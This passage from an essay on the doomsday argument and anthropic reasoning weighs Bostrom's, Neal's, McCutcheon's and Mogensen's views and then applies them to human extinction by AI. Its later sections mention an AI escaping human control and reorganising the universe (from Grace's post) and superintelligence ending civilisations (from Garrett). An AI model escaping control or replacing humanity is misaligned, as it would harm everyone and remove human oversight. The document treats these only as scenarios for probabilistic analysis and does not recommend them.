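Merely suspecting that there are other civilisations doesn't cancel the shift, because the cancellation depends on knowing what proportion of them are small. Suppose you think it equally likely that 90 per cent or 10 per cent of civilisations are small. People among the first 200 billion in their civilisation make up about one in 100 of all observers in the first case, and one in 900 in the second. Learning that you are one of them raises the probability that most civilisations are small from 50 to 90 per cent, which in turn raises the probability that humanity is small from 50 to 82 per cent.

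Olum finds it strange that our prospects should depend on civilisations too far away ever to affect us. Bostrom replies that these civilisations affect only what it is reasonable for us to believe, not the physical chance of a disaster. Olum raises a similar objection using quantum mechanics. Suppose a quantum event determines how many people there will be. If every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, both the small and the large populations exist and the shift disappears, but if only one outcome happens, the shift remains. The risk of extinction would then seem to depend on how one interprets quantum mechanics.

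### McCutcheon's theories of early extinction

McCutcheon thinks that the case of the unknown proportion is what Carter's argument was really about. In the examples Carter published, the hypotheses were general theories, such as the theory that life is common on habitable planets. They were never single chance events, such as whether one particular species dies out. McCutcheon therefore applies Carter's rule to theories about the chance, x, that a species like ours ends after 200 billion people instead of 200 trillion. On each theory, the probability that a random observer is among the first 200 billion of their species is

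1 / (1,000 − 999x).

After Bayes' theorem has adjusted the probability of each value of x, the new probability of early extinction is the average of x. If it was 50 per cent to begin with, the result depends on how one's beliefs about x were spread out:

| Prior beliefs about the chance of early extinction | Posterior probability of early extinction |
|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 50% |
| Most likely somewhere near 50% | 66% |
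| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% | 86% |
| Most likely close to 0 or 100% | 95% or 97%, for two such distributions |
| Either exactly 0 or exactly 100% | 99.9% |

The top row matches the self-indication assumption's answer, and the bottom row matches the urn version of the doomsday argument. McCutcheon attributes both to extreme priors.

McCutcheon suggests that Carter would have favoured values of x near 0 or 100 per cent, because the 1983 paper treats the intermediate case as the least plausible when discussing how long intelligence takes to evolve. That discussion is weak evidence about extinction. Humanity faces several unrelated dangers, and it is quite plausible that a species in our position sometimes survives them and sometimes doesn't. If so, the shift would be towards the smaller end of the range.

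This approach also explains a concession in Leslie's 1996 book. Leslie imagines that you are in a small room, and that God will fill a room 90,000 times larger unless two dice land on double six. Leslie says that if you know the dice are fair, the probability of a double six remains one in 36 even though you are in the small room. But if you suspect that someone has loaded them, being in the small room gives you a reason to expect a double six. Leslie attributes the difference partly to indeterminism. McCutcheon replies that it depends on whether you already know the chance, and that indeterminism is irrelevant. This seems right, and it provides a way to calculate how much weaker the argument becomes, which Leslie's own estimate lacked.

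### Neal and the missing factor of 1/N

Neal, a statistician, rejects both the self-sampling and the self-indication assumptions as ad hoc. He recommends a method he calls Full Non-indexical Conditioning, in which you treat everything you remember, however irrelevant it seems, as evidence that *someone* with those memories exists. You leave out the "indexical" information that this person is you.

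Neal's method gives no shift when applied to the doomsday argument. Your memories include your approximate birth rank, so only a person with about that rank could have them. The probability that this person has all your other memories too is tiny, but it is the same for every total population large enough to include that rank, because people born later don't affect it. Using both of the rejected assumptions together gives the same result, but Neal doesn't have to specify a reference class.

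The method doesn't work in a universe so large that someone with your exact memories was bound to exist somewhere, because you would learn nothing from that person's existence. Neal doubts that this is a practical problem. Even if each of the brain's 100 billion neurons stored only one bit, the number of possible sets of memories would have about 30 billion digits, while the number of stars in the observable universe has about 23 digits.

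Neal also gives examples in which the 1/N factor seems clearly wrong. The hundred inhabitants of a Himalayan village know that theirs is the highest in the world, but not whether the world contains a few million people or a few billion. Doomsday reasoning implies that being among the hundred highest people on Earth should make them favour a few million by a factor of a thousand. Yet there would be a highest village in either case. Similarly, if an asteroid were about to hit the opposite side of the world and you expected to be the last person to die, the same reasoning would require you to start doubting the historical evidence that billions of people lived before you.

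Brewer and colleagues accept that the last human alive should lower their estimate of the past population, though they expect strong historical evidence to keep the effect small. They reject Neal's method because of what it implies about life elsewhere. A prisoner who has spent her whole life in a cell, with no idea how often life arises on habitable planets, might consider every order of magnitude equally likely. Under Neal's method, her existence alone would make her 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one habitable planet in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues regard this as another case of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Neal thinks the philosopher's reasoning appears correct when two theories disagree only about how densely observers occur, but finds the case unclear when they disagree about the size of the universe.

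Brewer and colleagues avoid Alice's conclusion by adding the indexical information that Neal leaves out, which they represent as a random selection of Alice from everyone who exists. The probability that someone with Alice's characteristics, apart from her birth rank, exists is proportional to N. The probability that this person also has Alice's birth rank is 1/N, which cancels the first factor. Neal stops there, but Brewer and colleagues multiply by another 1/N for the chance that the selection picks Alice, and this restores the whole doomsday shift. McCutcheon's calculation in effect divides by the average population that each theory predicts, instead of by N itself, so it shifts the probabilities of theories but not of chance events whose probabilities we already know.

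Whether to include the extra factor depends on whether random selection is a good model of being someone. Brewer and colleagues compare the selection to running a simulation of a universe and, if any beings arise in it, receiving a report about one of them. With one report per universe, a report from the person with Alice's birth rank is less likely when N is larger. But everyone who exists has a point of view. If every person sent a report, histories of 200 billion and 200 trillion people would each produce exactly one from that birth rank, so receiving it would not favour either history.

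Brewer and colleagues justify the selection by saying that nobody could predict which of the N observers is doing the reasoning. Supporters of the self-indication assumption can agree with that. The two sides disagree about whether a universe with more observers should have a higher probability in the first place. Anyone who says it should must also accept that Alice can conclude from her cell that life is common.

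## Which observers count, and what follows for extinction by AI

Anyone who treats their own existence as a random selection has to decide which group of observers to count. Carter chose human beings, but a narrower class might include only people who know some probability theory, and a wider one might include aliens, our remote descendants or conscious machines. Each choice gives a different N and so a different doomsday shift. This is the *reference-class problem*. It matters for AI because machines could end humanity by replacing it.

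### Choosing the class to suit the question

Leslie thought that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on" which class of observers we use, and that we may choose it according to what we want to know. *The Doomsday Argument* illustrates this with coloured balls. Suppose you want to know how many balls in an urn are red, and their colours shade gradually from pink to purple. You can draw the boundary of "red" wherever you like, check whether the ball you drew falls inside it, and calculate as before. If you move the boundary, you are answering a different question. Leslie likewise saw nothing wrong with counting descendants who have three arms or godlike intelligence as human, or with leaving them out if we only care about the future of people like us.

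Bostrom objects that some reference classes give absurd results. If your class is everyone born on the same day as you or later, you are extraordinarily early in it unless humanity ends very soon. If your class is everyone born either on the day you were born or after 2002, you would have had reason to expect extinction in the first few months of 2003.

Leslie's answer, which he credited to Carter, was that the prior probability of humanity ending in the very week of your birth is tiny, so the probability stays small even after a large shift. But in another of Bostrom's examples the prior isn't tiny. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and you think there is a 25 per cent chance of this happening before 2100.

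The argument's estimate of the risk depends on which observers count. Suppose the prior probability of extinction before 2100 is 25 per cent. Suppose also that there will have been 110 billion humans in total if it happens, 5 billion of whom knew about DNA, and 1.1 trillion if it doesn't, 500 billion of whom knew. Reasoning as a random human multiplies the odds of early extinction by 10 and raises its probability to 77 per cent, while reasoning as a random person who knows about DNA multiplies the odds by 100 and gives 97 per cent. Leslie can't say that the two calculations answer different questions, because they are about the same event and start from the same prior.

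Bostrom also discusses someone with haemophilia who estimates how many haemophiliacs there will ever be by reasoning as if they were a random one. Fitting the class to the question in this way seems sensible if haemophiliacs will remain a constant share of humanity. But gene therapy might eliminate the condition long before humanity ends, and a haemophiliac surely has no reason to expect the therapy to work just because its success would mean that fewer haemophiliacs come after them.

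### Bostrom's observer-moments

Bostrom's own solution starts by sampling *observer-moments*, short stretches of one observer's life, instead of whole observers. Under the *strong self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random one from its reference class. *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, gives the example of a man who spends two hours in one room and one hour in another, and can't remember how long he has been in either. At any moment, he should think it two-thirds likely that he is in the first room.

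This change removes the doomsday shift only once Bostrom also lets the class vary from one moment to the next. In the example, if a coin lands tails, a machine creates one black-bearded man. If it lands heads, the machine creates a black-bearded man and a white-bearded man in separate rooms. Everyone spends an hour in the dark, then an hour with a light and a mirror. The black-bearded man is in our position, because he exists either way. The white-bearded man is like the later generations who exist only if humanity survives.

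Suppose each hour of each man's life counts as one moment, and all the moments belong to one class. A man sees a black beard in one moment out of two after tails, and in one out of four after heads. Seeing a black beard therefore makes tails twice as likely as heads, which is a small-scale version of the doomsday shift. If the man who sees his black beard instead leaves the dark moments and the white-bearded man's moments out of his class, every remaining moment is one of seeing a black beard, however the coin landed. He has then learned nothing about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 50 per cent.

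The doomsday argument needs the minds of the distant future to be in the same reference class as ours. *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of Bostrom's book, notes that these minds may have very different beliefs and interests from ours and may even run on different hardware. If we leave them out of the class, the argument gives us no reason to think a future full of them is less likely. Bostrom concedes that the argument is stronger against a future with vast numbers of people very similar to us, because even a fairly narrow class would include them.

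One problem with this solution is that the man changes his mind strangely when the light comes on. In the dark, he thinks that if his beard is black, the probability of tails is two-thirds, but when he sees that it is black, he says one half. While he is in the dark, you could sell him a ticket for 66 cents that pays a dollar if the coin landed tails, with a refund if his beard is white. If it is black, he will sell the ticket back to you for 51 cents, losing 15 cents whichever way the coin landed.

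Bostrom (2000), in his earlier doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, admits that the man appears to break the normal rule for updating on evidence. He replies that the man has also lost some information, since he can no longer truthfully think "at this moment I don't know the colour of my beard". This is a weak reason to change one's mind about a coin, because we lose information of this kind whenever time passes and it doesn't normally affect such opinions. But Bostrom claims only that the loss could be relevant, which would permit rejecting the doomsday shift but not require it. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* takes the opposite view, that anyone who rejects the self-indication assumption must accept the doomsday argument.

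The reference class also can't be too narrow. We measure the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a large enough universe, a few observers will measure that temperature through illusion or freak accident, even if the true temperature is different. Our measurement should favour a theory on which nearly everyone measures 2.7 degrees over one on which only those few do. But if your class includes only moments that you couldn't tell apart from your own, the measurement can't favour either theory, because everyone in the class measures 2.7 degrees on both.

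Bostrom suspects that the choice of a class between this limit and all observers will always be partly subjective, like the choice of a prior. On this view, an anthropic argument is scientifically respectable if it works with every class a reasonable person might use. Carter's estimate of the number of improbable steps in evolution does fairly well on this test. It would fail with a class restricted to observers who believe their planet is about 4.5 billion years old, but such a class seems arbitrary. The doomsday argument does badly because it requires a very inclusive class.

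The same test creates a problem for Bostrom's solution. If it is arbitrary to exclude observers for believing that their planet has a different age, it also seems arbitrary to exclude future people merely for knowing that they have a higher birth rank. To justify excluding them, we would need them to differ from us in more important ways, and we don't know whether they will.

Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, doubts that the reference-class problem counts against the doomsday argument in particular, since all reasoning from frequencies involves choosing a class. An insurer, for instance, must decide whether to classify a driver by age, town or car. But the insurer can check which classification best predicts accidents, and we have no such way to tell whether we are typical of a class whose members mostly don't exist yet.

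### Leslie and Bostrom on machines

Leslie hoped to avoid the question of machines by looking only a few centuries ahead. In his 1996 book, he wrote that there was presumably little chance that human thought processes would be transferred to machines in that time in a way that would encourage people to call the machines human. Those centuries would be heavily populated if nothing went wrong, so the doomsday argument could still give us reason to worry about them, whatever we decided about our remote descendants.

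Yet Leslie took the possibility of replacement seriously. In the essay of the same year, he reported that people working on AI often expected computers to overtake humans during the next century. Several thought it might be good if computers replaced all of us, since computers could be happier, longer-lived and smarter. At least one had announced that he was working towards this, and Leslie warned that the computers might soon be doing so themselves. He thought it far from clear that computers would ever be conscious. These views are consistent, because machines could replace us without being people.

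Bostrom replied that many people who had thought seriously about the subject expected machines with human-level thought in the first half of this century. In 2026, that forecast looks far better on capability than one that puts such machines in later centuries. AI systems can already do research mathematics and much of the other intellectual work that only people could do in 1996. But Leslie's prediction was about machines that people would call human. Nobody has transferred a human mind to a computer, and people don't generally call today's systems human. Their ability to do this work also doesn't settle whether they are conscious.

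Bostrom also points out that humans might turn into "posthumans" who belong to a different reference class. In that case, the doomsday argument would show only that the change is likely to come before vastly more humans have lived.

### A worked example with three outcomes

Suppose the future has three possible outcomes. Humanity may die out after 200 billion people have lived and leave no successors. Conscious machines may replace humanity after 200 billion people have lived and bring the total number of observers to 200 trillion. Or humanity may expand until 200 trillion people have lived. We know we are among the first 200 billion.

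| Outcome | Prior | Posterior if machines count | Posterior if machines don't count | Posterior under the self-indication assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, no successors | 10% | 99% | 50% | 10% |
| Replacement by conscious machines | 10% | 0.1% | 50% | 10% |
| Human expansion | 80% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 80% |

If machines count, only the first outcome has a small N, so its odds relative to each of the others rise by a factor of 1,000. If machines don't count, replacement also has an N of 200 billion, and the odds of both kinds of extinction relative to expansion rise by the same factor. The self-indication assumption cancels the shift in the usual way. Bostrom's solution can produce the same figures as the last column if we don't count the machines or any future humans who are very unlike us.

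The probability that humans die out, with or without successors, rises from 20 per cent to more than 99 per cent whether or not machines count as observers. Counting them mainly changes what we should expect to come afterwards. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, counts machines and concludes that humans are very unlikely to last for many millions of years. It also concludes that a much larger or longer-lived civilisation of machines is very unlikely to replace them.

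The result is stranger for a person who isn't sure whether the machines would be conscious. Suppose the class includes all conscious beings, and the 10 per cent for replacement is split equally between conscious and unconscious machines. Because unconscious machines add no observers, the odds shift in their favour by a factor of 1,000. The probability that our successors would be conscious, if we have any, falls from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent without any evidence from examining the machines.

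Brewer and colleagues accept reasoning of this kind, and think the choice of reference class is harmless if the class is large enough. They say that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans are a large proportion of all conscious beings, and that it best fits the hypothesis that you are the only conscious being. With the populations in this example, however, the evidence is strong.

The table also doesn't identify a cause of extinction. Humanity could die out without successors because of a war, a virus or an AI that destroyed us and then stopped working. If AI accounted for four of the original ten percentage points, it would account for about 40 of the 99 afterwards, which is the same share. Leslie's increase from 5 to 40 per cent likewise covers all dangers combined. The Edge essay acknowledges that the argument provides no evidence about whether AI will be responsible.

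### A barrier ahead of us

The self-indication assumption leaves the priors in the table unchanged, but it can produce its own doomsday argument once we consider other civilisations. Grace (2010) claims this in *SIA doomsday*, a blog post about what the economist Robin Hanson calls the *Great Filter*. The filter is whatever stops lifeless matter from regularly producing civilisations that spread visibly through space. We see no such civilisations, so at least one step on the way must be very hard. That step might be behind us, like the origin of life, or ahead of us, like surviving our own technology.

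Suppose, for example, that in some region of space either one civilisation reaches our stage and goes on to spread, or 1,000 reach our stage and only one spreads. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, our chance of spreading is about 50 per cent. But the second contains 1,000 times as many people in our position, so the self-indication assumption makes it 1,000 times as likely as the first. Our chance of spreading then falls to about 0.2 per cent.

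*SIA won't doom you* at first finds no flaw in this, then objects that arguments about the filter depend on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. The objection is serious because if civilisations could only have begun to appear recently, there might be many at our stage, none of which has had time to reach us, and no barrier ahead. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* starts by criticising the argument but concludes that it works.

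Grace later extended the conclusion beyond the self-indication assumption. According to *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, which summarises her thesis, Neal's method also increases the expected size of the barriers ahead. So does the self-sampling assumption, but only for barriers between stages of development that the reference class includes.

AI fits this kind of barrier poorly. In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace considers an AI that escapes human control and reorganises the reachable universe for its own purposes. Such an AI would itself spread visibly from our star. If another civilisation nearby had already produced one, we would probably see the results. So if we are about to produce one, we are the first in our part of the universe and the whole filter is behind us, which the self-indication assumption makes unlikely.

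The title overstates the case, because this reasoning only counts against an AI that spreads through space. An AI that killed everyone but did not spread would be consistent with the barrier. Garrett (2024) proposes in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that artificial superintelligence ends most technical civilisations within 200 years, before they can settle securely on several planets. This can explain why we see no other civilisations only if the superintelligence also almost always fails to spread.

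### Importance instead of birth rank

Mogensen looks for a doomsday argument that the self-indication assumption can't cancel, and bases it on importance instead of birth rank. A person's importance depends on the greatest expected difference, for better or worse, that any action open to them would make to the value of human history, whether or not they take that action.

The astronomer Carl Sagan called our era "the time of perils", because humanity can now destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe by settling other planets. If Sagan was right, even a tiny influence on the risk of extinction makes us extremely important. Mogensen estimates that we would rank in the top 0.01 per cent of all humans by importance if humanity had a long future, but only in the top 10 per cent if it died out soon.

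In the formal version, 10 billion important people live through the time of perils, and the total population is either 100 billion, if extinction comes early, or 100 trillion. A random human is 1,000 times as likely to be one of the important people if the total is 100 billion. Learning that you are an important person therefore raises a 5 per cent prior for early extinction to 98 per cent, just as learning your birth rank would.

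Mogensen thinks that the self-indication assumption cancels the evidence from your birth rank but not the evidence from your importance. You already know "I am here now", in a place and time that someone occupies on either hypothesis, and the self-indication assumption cancels the shift toward early extinction from that knowledge. The same knowledge implies that you were born before anyone who exists only in the longer history, so learning your birth rank adds nothing. It doesn't imply that you are important, so Mogensen treats your importance as further evidence for early extinction.

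This last step is a mistake. If you know you are one of the 100 billion people who exist on both hypotheses, your chance of being one of the 10 billion important people is 10 per cent on both, because all the important people are among those 100 billion. Learning that you are important then favours neither hypothesis. So the self-indication assumption cancels this argument too, and someone who already accepts the original doomsday argument should not apply the shift a second time.

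Mogensen considers several ways to avoid the conclusion. One is to suppose that the risk never falls, so that we are not unusually important. But a constant risk of 15 per cent per century would give humanity less than an even chance of lasting 450 years. Mogensen leans towards concluding instead that we can hardly affect the risk. That would discourage anyone trying to prevent extinction, but we need not accept it if our importance adds nothing to what we already knew.

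### Estimates of AI risk

People who estimate the probability of extinction by AI generally consider what the systems can do, how well developers can control them, and how companies and governments are likely to behave. The doomsday argument plays no visible part in the best-known estimates of 2025 and 2026. These estimates are best understood as priors, which a believer in the argument would still have to shift toward early extinction. The size of the shift would depend on how many people would live if humanity survived, so it can't be calculated from the estimated risk alone.
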